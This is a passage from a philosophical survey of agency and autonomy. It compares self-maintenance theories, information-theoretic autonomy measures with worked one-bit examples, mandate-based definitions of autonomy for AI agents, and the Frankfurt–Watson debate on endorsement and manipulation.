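| Agency | Anticipates, and adjusts its dealings with the environment in time | A thermostat with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
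| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, do or need | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed range of options |

The order depends on which relations a system retains, not on its stage of evolution, and it leaves some pairs of systems unranked. "Autonomy" here means self-production, so a cell could have it without controlling its behaviour at all.

The requirement to anticipate brings this theory closer to the three-part definition, in which agents choose by predicted value. But López-Díaz and Gershenson count a self-producing system as anticipating whenever it uses its present state and traces of its past to steer what happens next. A bacterium that compares the sugar level around it with the level a moment ago might qualify.

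They also criticise Barandiaran and colleagues' definition as too permissive, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all return to a stable state. This seems unfair because the definition requires much more than stability, although the candle shows that the criticism has some basis.

### Acting against survival

People often do things that don't help them survive. Contraception is a problem for a different theory, which derives goals from evolution. On that theory, a frog's response to small black spots is about flies because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat and reproduce. The self-maintenance view can accommodate contraception more easily, because preventing reproduction doesn't stop a person from surviving and may protect her health. Reproduction is harder for this view to explain. For example, a Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies might have lived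 longer if it had stayed at sea.

Self-sacrifice is an even harder case. Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent's adjustments help to maintain at least some of the processes that constitute it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends ends every process that keeps him alive. Taken strictly, the definition implies that he is not an agent in this interaction, even though the act is clearly his own.

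A defender could say that an agent only has to be the kind of system that generally maintains itself, even if some of its acts do the opposite. The soldier would then be an agent, but the proposal would still not explain his goal, as it was supposed to.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the processes in their network can be patterns of brain activity, loops of movement and sensation, or social habits, as well as chemical reactions. Someone who walks by the river every morning may feel restless when she misses a day. Her habit is precarious because it would fade if she stopped walking, so it can give her a goal unconnected with bodily survival. Social norms can work similarly, because breaking a norm that a person has taken on can damage her identity among other people. If the soldier had run away, his body would have survived, but he might have lost his identity as a loyal comrade.

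That identity doesn't survive the grenade either, except in other people's memories. Running away might have destroyed it, but that doesn't mean dying maintains it. If we say instead that the platoon maintains itself through him, as a hive does through a bee that dies after stinging, the goal would seem to belong to the platoon, and we still wouldn't know what made it his.

The appeal to habits also counts too many norms as a person's own. Each cigarette strengthens the craving for the next, so a smoking habit maintains itself and would fade without cigarettes. By this standard, an unwilling addict's craving has its own norms, although he wants to be rid of it. One person may have many such habits with conflicting needs. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a living thing can have several levels of autonomy, including metabolic, immune, neural and social ones, but this doesn't tell us which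 level's norms are the person's own when they conflict. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still treats agency as organised autonomy at every scale from protocells to humans, and argues that we must talk of norms, intentions and reasons when describing such systems.

### Machines with nothing to lose

A mouse's body depends on its activity in a way that a robot vacuum cleaner's parts do not. The vacuum cleaner does something like self-maintenance when it returns to its dock to charge, but if it runs flat, it can sit intact in a cupboard for years. A mouse that stops eating soon dies and decays. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a fixed function.

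This would also exclude far more capable machines, such as a robot that has a detailed model of itself, treats some outcomes as good and others as bad, and carries out plans that take months, but leaves all its repairs to engineers. The robot is an agent under the three-part definition, and a comparison with medicine suggests that this is the better verdict. If machines take over the work of a patient's lungs and kidneys, her body does less to maintain itself, but she is no less of an agent when she decides to write a letter. A defender of the self-maintenance requirement would point out that her cells still renew themselves, but her decision seems to be an act because it follows from her beliefs and values, whatever her cells are doing. Self-maintenance may therefore explain why some goals belong to a system without being necessary for agency.

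According to Kiverstein and colleagues, engineers who want a machine with its own needs have found it difficult to design one that physically produces and sustains itself. Some researchers have instead built robots that acquire self-sustaining habits, in which patterns of movement and sensation take the place of metabolism.

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to model such habits with the mathematics of free energy. They admit that it also applies to swinging pendulums, which we can describe as inferring each other's hidden states when they synchronise. They therefore distinguish pendulums from systems that choose actions to reduce the free energy they expect in future, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food. Critics reply that the underlying mathematics covers only symmetrical interactions, so it cannot describe interactional asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues think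 it is too early to give up, but in 2022 they knew of nobody who had built the models they called for.

Software might have something at stake without a body. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) compares an autonomous agent on a public blockchain with the three conditions, but approaches normativity only through an economic precondition. A program that has to earn money to keep running would have something to lose. Even so, it would depend mostly on other people's computers to keep it in existence, and those computers would not depend on it.

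Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that machines are unlikely ever to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects the people who made them. Their argument rests on the history of life, in which organisms have had to find food, avoid being eaten and make their own chemical components. This history is a good reason to doubt that existing machines have needs of their own, but a weaker reason to doubt that future ones could. On the self-maintenance view, whether a need is a system's own depends on how the system works now, so if chemists built a living cell from scratch, its need for sugar would be its own even though people made it. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise allow that a synthetic nonliving system could be an agent if it renewed its own constraints, had norms of viability and could anticipate.

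### Putting the conditions into mathematics

According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, McGregor objected in 2016 that the three conditions describe how agents appear to us and are difficult to express mathematically. He proposed formalising the observer's point of view instead, using Dennett's intentional stance. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* replies that predicting a system's behaviour does not explain the mechanism that causes it. It also separates the problem of how a system sets its own boundary from the problem of how it starts its own actions, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat together. A system that sets its own boundary would still need something inside it to start its actions, and a system could start its own actions even if someone else had drawn its boundary.

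Barandiaran and colleagues accept that their definition is unfinished. Ideally, we could apply it almost automatically to a simulation with unlabelled variables to find the system, its norms and whether it is an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert come closest to this for norms, but they have not yet shown how to find the system. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a mark of agency in a system's own dynamics. The mark is a loop in which the system forms a simplified version of its detailed states, which then influences those states. If the simplified version can misrepresent the system, it would be a basic self-model.

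Some critics doubt that biology needs the concept of agency. *Biological agency* argues that it is theoretically unsound to claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. But goals could come from self-maintenance even if that claim is false, since making enzymes and repairing membranes are mechanisms. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that agency adds a kind of organisation to mechanisms, not an extra force. One test they propose for it is to disable a constraint and see whether the system restores it.

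López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a score for how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into useful responses. The score is the share of these parts that work and that the system itself maintains, weighted by their importance for viability. Suppose a cell relies on three working receptors with weights of 5, 3 and 2, makes the first two itself and gets the third from a host. Its score is (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. A robot scores 0 if a factory made all its sensors and only engineers repair them. They present the score as a first approximation. It depends on which parts an observer counts as relevant and where she draws the line between the cell and its host.

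## Formal measures of autonomy

A cell that makes most of its own parts is autonomous in one sense of the word, but researchers who try to measure autonomy often have something else in mind. Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What Is It?*, introduces a journal issue devoted to clarifying the concept, and warns readers not to expect all the clarifications to be equivalent or even consistent. Most formal proposals aim at one of four things:

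1. Independence from outside influence. A sealed clock keeps ticking in the same way whatever happens in the room.
2. Determination by one's own past. What a person says next in a conversation depends on what she remembers, not only on what she has just heard.
3. Generation of one's own goals. A child decides to build a den without anyone suggesting it.
4. Freedom from another's authority. A freelancer whose contract has ended no longer has to follow the client's instructions.

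A system can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in the others. An employee may think up her own projects even though her manager has the authority to cancel them. A coin toss may be independent of everything else in the room, but earlier tosses do not determine it.

### A circular definition

The forum post's definition of an agent, which Krakovna criticised, is circular. It requires an agent to be able to affect its surroundings, and to perceive them without help from another agent, so we need to know which other things are agents to find out whether something is one.

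If two machines can act on their surroundings but each can see only through pictures the other sends, the definition allows either one to be the agent. If the first machine is an agent, the second is not, because it needs an external agent in order to see. The first then relies only on a non-agent, which is consistent with its being an agent. The same reasoning works if the machines are swapped.

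It gives no consistent answer for three machines in a ring, where A relies on B, B on C, and C on A. If A is an agent, then C is not, so B is, and therefore A is not. If A is not an agent, the same steps imply that it is.

One way to avoid circularity is to define agency first, without mentioning autonomy. Another is to define autonomy in terms that do not involve agents, such as probabilities.

### Goals and motivations

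Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define agency first. Their framework has three levels:

- An object has a set of features and a set of actions that it can perform.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

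Luck and d'Inverno allow an agent's goal to belong entirely to someone else. They count a cup as an agent while it stores a person's coffee, and a rock as an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. A waiter who finds a half-full cup of tea in a café has to decide whether a customer is still using it, which would make it an agent, or whether it is just an object to clear away. Under the three-part definition, the cup is never an agent because it has neither a self-model nor a valuation.

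If agents can get their goals from other agents, the first goal in the chain must come from somewhere else, and Luck and d'Inverno use motivations as the source. Greed, for example, can produce the goal of robbing a bank, but it is not itself a state of affairs that anyone could bring about. A motivation resembles what the three-part definition calls a valuation, because it can favour many different states and so produce different goals as circumstances change.

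Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement makes it fit tyres to cars. When its power runs low, hunger produces the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, self-preservation produces the goal of taking a break. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

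But somebody imposed the motivations. A factory that wants tyres on cars can give a robot the goal of fitting them, or it can install a motivation that reliably produces this goal. The robot does the same work either way, so it is hard to see why it should count as autonomous only in the second case. Hunger may seem more like the robot's own motivation, especially to someone who thinks that goals come from survival, but the factory chose to include that too.

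The formal part of the framework does not close this gap, because it requires only that the set of motivations is not empty and that the rule for choosing actions takes the motivations as an input. A rule can take an input without using it, so a programmer could meet the formal requirement by adding a motivation that does nothing. The definition in words rules this out by requiring that a motivation be able to produce goals. But Luck and d'Inverno leave how motivations produce goals to later work, and do not discuss where the motivations come from. They also treat autonomy as all or nothing, so under their definition a robot with one installed motivation is as autonomous as a person.

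### Information from a system's own past

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, measure autonomy without mentioning goals or agents. Their measure is how much a system's present state tells us about its next state, once we know what the environment has been doing. For a single step,

A = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E).

Here S is the system's present state, S′ is its next state and E is the present state of the environment. H(S′ | E) is our uncertainty about the next state when we know E, and H(S′ | S, E) is our uncertainty when we also know S. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

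A simpler version leaves out the environment:

A* = I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S).

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, add a measure of outside influence, I(S′; E | S), which is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what its present state provides. They call the system informationally closed when this measure is zero.

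We can calculate all three quantities for one-bit systems. Suppose E is a second bit, set by a fresh coin toss at every step, and the system's starting state is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| System | Rule for the next state | A | A* | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | Opposite of S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switcher | Flips if E is 1, otherwise stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |

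The copier has no autonomy because we can already predict its next state from E, so learning S adds nothing. Nothing helps us predict the coin's next state. E doesn't help us predict the clock's next state either, but S determines it completely, so learning S removes one bit of uncertainty.

The switcher's rule is the logical operation "exclusive or". If we know E, S completely determines the next state, so A is 1. If we do not know E, the system is equally likely to flip or stay, so knowing S does not help predict the next state and A* is 0. Krakauer and colleagues give this as the standard example of a system and an environment that determine the next state only jointly.

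Independence from the environment is different from determination by one's own past, as the coin and the switcher show. Nothing outside the coin influences it, but its own past has no effect on it either. What the switcher does next always depends on both its environment and its own state. People are more like the switcher, since what we do usually depends on both what happens to us and what we are like.

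A one-bit system can score at most one bit, so the clock gets the maximum score on both A and A*, and its independence is also perfect. But it has no self-model, treats no state as good or bad, and pursues no goals. A bit that never changes scores just as well, so a stone, with or without a chalk mark, has as much measured autonomy as the clock. A system's own past may have to influence what it does next for it to govern itself, but this is clearly not enough.

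The neuroscientist Anil Seth has proposed a similar measure based on Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one variable improves predictions of another. His measure treats a system as autonomous to the extent that its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what the past of outside variables allows. The test usually relies on linear predictions, so it would still give the clock a perfect score but would fail to detect autonomy in the switcher. The best linear prediction from S and E is that the switcher's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although the two bits together determine it.

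### Who controls whom

The measures A and A* give different results for some systems. In the working-paper version of *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A for systems that cannot influence their environment and A* for systems that fully control it.

Two simple systems show that A and A* can each give the wrong answer. A plant opens its leaves when it gets light and closes them when it gets dark, so its states alternate regularly. A* is 1 bit, but the sun causes this regularity, so A is correct to give 0. In the second system, a timer alternates between on and off and controls a lamp. If we treat the lamp as the environment, A is again 0, because the timer's state can be read from the lamp. But the timer produces the pattern, so the 1 bit given by A* is correct.

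The numbers are the same for the plant and the timer, so we have to know which side is in control before we can choose the right measure. But that is much of what we wanted to learn from the measure. Ay and colleagues recognise this problem and describe it as one of attributing control. Most interesting systems also fall between the two extremes, because they and their environment influence each other.

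An experiment can often settle the matter. If we move the plant into a dark cupboard and its leaves still open every morning, it has its own clock. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore also defined versions of their measures that use the results of interventions instead of observed frequencies.

Memory causes a different problem, because A depends on how far back we look. Imagine a device that records whether a doorbell rang in each of the last two minutes. Each minute, it adds a new record and drops the oldest. If we know only whether the bell is ringing now, A is 1 bit, because one of the two records in the device's next state comes from its memory. If we also know whether the bell rang in the minute before, A falls to 0. In a research report for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Bertschinger (2009) found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple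 systems. A complete record of a person's surroundings since birth might account for much of what she remembers, and so lower her A.

The measures also presuppose a boundary between the system and its environment. Krakauer and colleagues hope to find that boundary by adding variables to a system one at a time and checking whether the enlarged system better predicts its own future. They want the method to apply to cells, ant colonies and societies, and to be usable by visitors to another planet who do not know what its living things look like.

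They prove that neither A nor A* can fall when the boundary widens, so a high score is poor evidence that the parts belong together. Two unrelated clocks score 2 bits together, twice as much as either one alone. Krakauer and colleagues also check whether widening the boundary reduces outside influence. This gives the right result for the clocks, because nothing outside influenced either one to begin with. But a boundary around the entire world would remove all outside influence, so the method still needs a reason to stop earlier. They expect that adding the limbs of a second animal would not help much in predicting the first. This is plausible for most animals, but less plausible when the two are fighting.

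### Autonomy in evolved automata

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on small artificial neural networks. Each network had sensors, motors and at most four units between them. Simulated evolution shaped the network's connections and what each unit did. The networks had to follow a path on a grid, where symbols indicated whether to turn left or right.

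The task had three versions, each with 50 separate runs of evolution. In the simplest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the other two, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so a network did best by working out what a symbol meant and remembering it. Albantakis took one network from the end of each run and kept the 97 that could complete every path: 50 from the simplest version, 31 from the version with two changing symbols, and 16 from the version with four. The internal wiring of these 97 networks differed greatly.

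Albantakis calculated A using the last four steps of sensor readings in place of the environment. A was close to 0 for the simplest task and about 1 bit for the other two. It hardly varied between networks that had evolved for the same task, so it reflected the demands of the task rather than how a particular network worked. She thinks the extra bit was probably the remembered meaning of the turn symbols. If so, it came from the environment and might disappear if the calculation included earlier sensor readings.

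The version of A based on interventions gave different results. To calculate it, a researcher puts the network into every possible state, including states it never enters while doing its task. For a light switch that nobody touches and that is always off, observation gives 0 bits, because there is no uncertainty to remove. Intervention gives 1 bit, because the switch stays on if we turn it on and stays off if we turn it off. The interventional score varied substantially between evolved networks that had solved the same task, although its correlation with the observed score was still 0.70.

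Albantakis also measured how much the units between the sensors and motors contributed to causing each movement. This contribution varied widely within every version of the task and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Integrated information, another measure, is how much the parts of a system constrain one another in ways that cannot be split into separate pieces. It is zero by definition for any network whose units do not form loops with each other, and some of the successful networks had none.

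Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, and that measures based on causes are better than measures based on observation. This fits the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour. But the experiment shows only that the measures disagree, not which of them tracks autonomy, because there was no independent way to tell which networks were autonomous. The argument for causal measures rests instead on the idea that autonomy depends on mechanism. None of the measures concerns where goals come from, and Albantakis decided in advance that all 97 networks would follow paths.

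However, she seems right to argue that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings, even if its content came from those surroundings. Someone who keeps a year-old promise acts more autonomously than someone who responds only to whoever is in the room, although both are responding to things that happened to them.

### The gap between a system and its observer

Horibe and Suzuki look for agency in the loop between a system's detailed states and the system's own simplified version of them. They also try to separate what the system does from how an observer describes it. The observer simplifies the same states differently and builds a model that treats the system as if it were pursuing a goal.

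This leaves two gaps. The internal gap is between what the system anticipates and what happens to it. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. If the oxygen does not run out, there is a mismatch. The external gap is between how the system works and the observer's model of it.

Horibe and Suzuki say that a system is an agent if and only if it has the self-influencing loop and its organisation was not designed from outside. A rolling stone is not an agent because it has no loop. The Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, controls itself through feedback but forms no simplified version of its states. Deep learning systems can have the whole loop, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because designers set the objective that shapes the loop. A bacterium has minimal agency,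 and humans have the most.

One worry is that the external gap depends on how much the observer knows. Someone who has never seen a thermostat will have a worse model of it than an engineer, but this does not make the thermostat more of an agent. Horibe and Suzuki anticipate this worry and deny that the gap consists of failed predictions. They accept that even a perfect model would not settle whether a system is an agent, because that depends on how the system's organisation arose.

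This reply makes the gap much less important to the argument. The test becomes whether a system generates its own organisation, which is close to generating its own goals. The evidence for bacteria is also less direct than it looks. When researchers reversed the usual link between warmth and lack of oxygen, the bacteria evolved to anticipate differently, but no individual bacterium had to revise its expectations. Natural selection shaped the bacteria much as training shapes a neural network, and neither system chose the process. The remaining difference is that somebody wrote down the network's objective, and it is not obvious why this should make the resulting goals less the network's own.

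### A higher level with its own law

Yoshiyuki Ohmura and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look for autonomy inside the system, in the relation between a higher level and a lower one. Let x be the lower-level state, such as the activity of neurons, and let X be a higher-level property that x determines, as the positions of the dots in a picture determine whether it shows a face. They first show that X cannot add anything to the explanation of what x does:

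1. Suppose that the next lower-level state depends on both levels, so x′ = p(x, X).
2. The lower level determines the higher one, so X = b(x).
3. Substituting gives x′ = p(x, b(x)), which depends on x alone.

To give the higher level an influence of its own, Ohmura and colleagues add something that x does not determine. This is a code, c, that specifies an equation for the lower level to satisfy. In their example, the system contains two neural networks, and the equation requires that applying the first network and then the second gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. The difference between the two results is an error, and the lower level adjusts itself to reduce it. When c changes, so does the equation, and the system starts to work towards something new. Leaving out some further variables, the two laws are

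x′ = p(x, error(x, c))

c′ = P(c).

The higher-level law P takes no input from x. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that starts an action.

But we can make a substitution like the one they use against X. If we write z for the pair (x, c), the two laws become a single law, z′ = F(z), for a single system. Ohmura and colleagues accept that c is physically stored and that nothing in their model breaks the laws of physics. The higher level is therefore independent only in the sense that one part of a physical system influences another part and is not influenced by it. A heating timer that sets the target to 20 °C by day and 16 °C by night has the same relation to the room. The timer affects the room's temperature and the room does not affect the timer, but this does not make the heating self-governing.

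Whether a part follows its own law can also depend on how we divide up the system. Suppose that c is a bit that flips at every step, and that x is a bit that flips whenever c is 1. Define a third bit, u, which is 1 when x and c differ and 0 when they are the same. The system then goes through four steps and starts again:

| Step | c | x | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
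| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we describe the system with x and c, it has a higher level that follows its own law, because c flips at each step regardless of x. But x and u describe the system just as completely, since we can work out c from them. In that description, the next x is the present u and the next u is the opposite of the present x, so neither bit follows a law of its own.

Ohmura and colleagues could reply that it is still a fact about this system that some division reveals an independent part. That is true, and not every system has one. For example, if a dial steps through five positions in a fixed cycle, there is no way to sort the positions into two groups so that the current group always determines the next. They could add that c matters because a particular piece of the system stores it, whereas u is only a comparison that we invented. The independence is therefore relative to a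 division but not arbitrary.

A greater difficulty is that independence may be the wrong criterion for autonomy. In this example, c is just the clock, yet it gets the highest possible score for autonomy and zero for outside influence on the information measures. In the full model, P can also respond to further variables, and Ohmura and colleagues say that the "I" changes beliefs and desires in the light of experience. If those variables carry information about what has happened at the lower level, the higher level is no longer independent of it, but if they do not, the "I" learns nothing. A person who kept choosing new goals without regard to how the old ones had turned out would be less self-governing than the rest of us. Ohmura and colleagues also admit that it is not yet clear how such a system would arrive at meaningful goals.

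### Autonomy as the absence of authority

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) defines autonomy without relying on a special inner mechanism. Writing about AI assistants for a company called Wyrde AI, he first sets a minimum for agency: standing intentions, perception, a way to assess what matters, choice under constraints, and learning from results. An agent that meets this minimum is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, and delegated otherwise. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person created and can revoke.

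Under Ferreira's definition, an agent can be autonomous whether it generates its own goals or receives them from its maker. If the maker keeps no authority over how the agent pursues them, it is autonomous from its first step. Ferreira therefore counts some agents as autonomous that Luck and d'Inverno do not, and vice versa. In the table, we apply both definitions to the same cases, assuming that everything except the clock meets Ferreira's minimum.

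| Case | Luck and d'Inverno | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre-fitting robot with motivations, whose task the factory can revoke | Autonomous | Delegated |
| Self-driving car without motivations, whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip | Not autonomous | Delegated |
| Agent with one fixed goal and no motivations, whose maker has given up all authority | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
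| Clock that serves nobody | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Ferreira defines agency without mentioning autonomy, so he avoids the forum post's circularity and doesn't give the clock the maximum score. His definition is useful for deciding who is responsible, since an agent with a mandate answers to whoever holds that mandate. If there is no mandate, he assigns responsibility to the agent's current owner.

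The drawback is that autonomy then depends on almost nothing about the agent itself. A company could make a delegated assistant autonomous by giving up its authority over it, without changing any code, and every information measure would stay the same. A human employee would also count as delegated while she works for her employer, however independently she thinks. It may be better to apply the distinction to particular tasks than to whole agents.

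Ferreira separates authority from ownership, and counts the power to shut an agent down as part of ownership. His definition therefore allows an agent to be autonomous even if its owner could do so at any moment. This seems too broad if the owner uses that power to control the agent. An owner might never give a trading program any instructions, but delete each version that loses money and keep the rest. The program would have no mandate, but the owner would shape what the surviving versions do at least as effectively as someone who gives orders.

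An agent can also be free from authority and still have goals that someone else chose. Its maker could install a goal and then give up all authority over the agent, which could go on pursuing that goal forever. People do not choose their earliest motives either, so whether a motive is someone's own may depend less on its origin than on whether they endorse it.

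## Self-governance, endorsement and manipulation

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He separates first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she did not want it, she has a second-order desire.

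Frankfurt focuses mainly on second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting it to make him take the drug. The doctor then has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition for it to move him to act.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares three people with the same irresistible addiction. One, the unwilling addict, wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. The craving he acts on is literally his own, but he can reasonably say that it moves him against his will.

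The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him to act. He can reason cleverly about how to get the drug without asking whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt thinks very young children and all animals that have desires are wantons.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt says that the addict's will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether or not he approved of it. But he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him to take it, and he may be morally responsible for doing so.

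All three follow a valuation that favours the drug, so the formal definition of agency doesn't distinguish them. We can do so with the parts it already has, because a self-model can represent the system's own values. Let g(W) describe a state in which valuation W guides the system's behaviour. The system endorses W if

V(g(W)) ≥ V(g(U)) for every alternative U that it considers,

where V is the valuation it uses to assess itself. Suppose the unwilling addict gives +3 to being guided by his wish to abstain and −4 to being guided by the craving. His self-model tells him that the craving is in control, and V tells him that this is bad. For the willing addict, the craving scores higher. The wanton never makes the comparison.

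On this reading, a system governs itself when it endorses the valuation that guides it. But the unwilling addict has two valuations, and the formula doesn't explain why V should be the one that gives the craving a negative value.

### Why one desire should speak for the person

Watson (1975) makes this objection in *Free Agency* by asking whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. A second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. If an addict doesn't care whether his wish to be rid of the craving prevails, it is hard to see why that wish represents him any better than the craving does. We could require a third-order desire in support of the second-order one, but the same question would arise about the third, and so on.

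Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a person wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, no question remains about whether she wants to want this. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to go on to higher orders doesn't explain why the commitment is hers. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action, not to desires. If commitment is what makes a desire a person's own, the higher orders may be unnecessary.

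In Frankfurt's lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right* (2005), the answer is wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, and none of her higher-order desires conflicts with it. She may still have other first-order desires that she disowns. Frankfurt imagines finding in himself a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. In his view, this desire gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak reason that others outweigh. It only gives him the problem of what to do about it.

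Wholeheartedness stops the regress because it is a fact about how the person's motive fits with her higher-order desires, so it needs no further desire. But people can also stop being in conflict because they are tired. Frankfurt counts acceptance "in weary resignation" as consent, so an unwilling addict could apparently become self-governing by giving up the struggle. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later answers stop the regress, but argues that, as criteria for being a person, one of them (identification) is too strong and another (satisfaction) is too weak.

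Watson himself holds that a person's values are her judgements about what is worth doing, and that these have a different source from her appetites. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in it. Upbringing can also produce desires that are not values. Someone raised to avoid divorce may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage. On Watson's view, a person acts freely to the extent that her values determine what moves her.

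Watson gives values this authority because nobody can step back from all of them at once. Rejecting one value requires relying on another. This shows that everyone needs some standpoint, but not that the values people state in a calm moment always represent them best. Emily, the chemistry student who left her doctorate against her own judgement, seems to have acted more like herself by leaving than she would have by staying.

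For Michael Bratman, identifying with a desire means deciding to treat it as a reason in one's planning, and then doing so. An addict might have a policy of giving his craving no weight when he plans his week, so he leaves his money at home and avoids the street where the dealer lives. Bratman thinks that such policies express a person's own standpoint because they keep her life coherent over time.

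The appeal to policies is probably the most useful of these answers for a formal definition, because a system's behaviour over months provides evidence of its policies. It also explains a policy's authority without appealing to a higher-order desire. But people can feel trapped by their plans. A woman may have organised ten years of her life around a career she chose to please her father, and it is not obvious that the plan represents her better than her growing wish to abandon it.

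### Why endorsement comes cheaply

All these answers assess a person's motives by standards that she already has. A system that judges possible changes to its values in this way will usually prefer to keep the ones it has:

1. A system with valuation V considers replacing it with another valuation, W.
2. It predicts that if it keeps V, it will take the action that V ranks highest. If it adopts W, it will take the action that W ranks highest.
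3. It compares the two results using V, because V is its present valuation.
4. No available action scores higher by V than the one V ranks highest, so keeping V scores at least as well as adopting W.

Alfred Mele's example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, illustrates this. Ann works exceptionally hard because she values her work above almost everything else. Beth has other interests, and their dean wants her to be more productive. He has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and neuroscientists then implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase any competing values.

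Suppose that the old Beth rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening at her desk at 3. If someone offered her Ann's values, she would refuse, because she would predict many evenings at her desk. The new Beth rates the desk at 9 and the friends at 2, so she would refuse to have her old values back. Each version of Beth endorses her own values, so we cannot tell from her endorsement how she got them.

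The argument assumes that the system's values affect the results only through its choices, which is not always true. A person who lies awake because she is so anxious to sleep would get more sleep if she cared less about it. People also have several values and can use some to criticise others. A father who finds in himself an inexplicable desire to kill his son, for example, can recognise it as implanted because he does not endorse it. But the more thoroughly a manipulator replaces someone's values, the fewer of her original values she has left with which to reject the new ones.

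### Three manipulation arguments

Philosophers usually discuss manipulation in connection with free will and moral responsibility. These differ from autonomy and from each other. Frankfurt's willing addict, for example, may be responsible even though his will is not free. But the arguments about manipulation also apply to autonomy, because they concern whether conduct that comes from implanted values is the person's own.

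Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do (determinism). Incompatibilists deny this. As McKenna (2012) explains, manipulation arguments for incompatibilism all describe a person whose psychology others have secretly shaped to have the structure that compatibilists consider sufficient for acting freely.

The case of Ann and Beth supports an argument about history:

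1. Ann governs herself when she chooses to work all evening.
2. Beth does not govern herself when she makes the same choice just after the procedure.
3. Ann and Beth are alike in every present psychological respect that matters.
4. Self-government therefore depends on more than a person's present psychology.

Frankfurt would reject the second premise. Compatibilists who think history matters can accept the whole argument, so it is not an argument against compatibilism in general. Incompatibilists can accept it too, unless determinism is true, in which case they would reject the first premise.

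1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) presents a similar case as part of an argument against all compatibilists. Manipulators alter Beth's character, and she chooses to study instead of going on a camping trip. The first premise is that she is not responsible for this choice. The second is that her choice does not differ in any relevant way from the actions of ordinary people in a deterministic world. The conclusion is that those people are not responsible either.

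Compatibilists who give a soft-line reply reject the second premise. They might point out that the manipulators changed Beth's character without her consent. Those who give a hard-line reply reject the first premise and accept that Beth may be responsible. Incompatibilists accept both premises.

Derk Pereboom tries to block the soft-line reply by moving from manipulation to ordinary life in small steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as endorsing his motive and being able to respond to reasons.

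| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that affects his brain just before he decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason this way |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world |

The argument has two premises:

1. Plum is not responsible in the first case.
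2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility.
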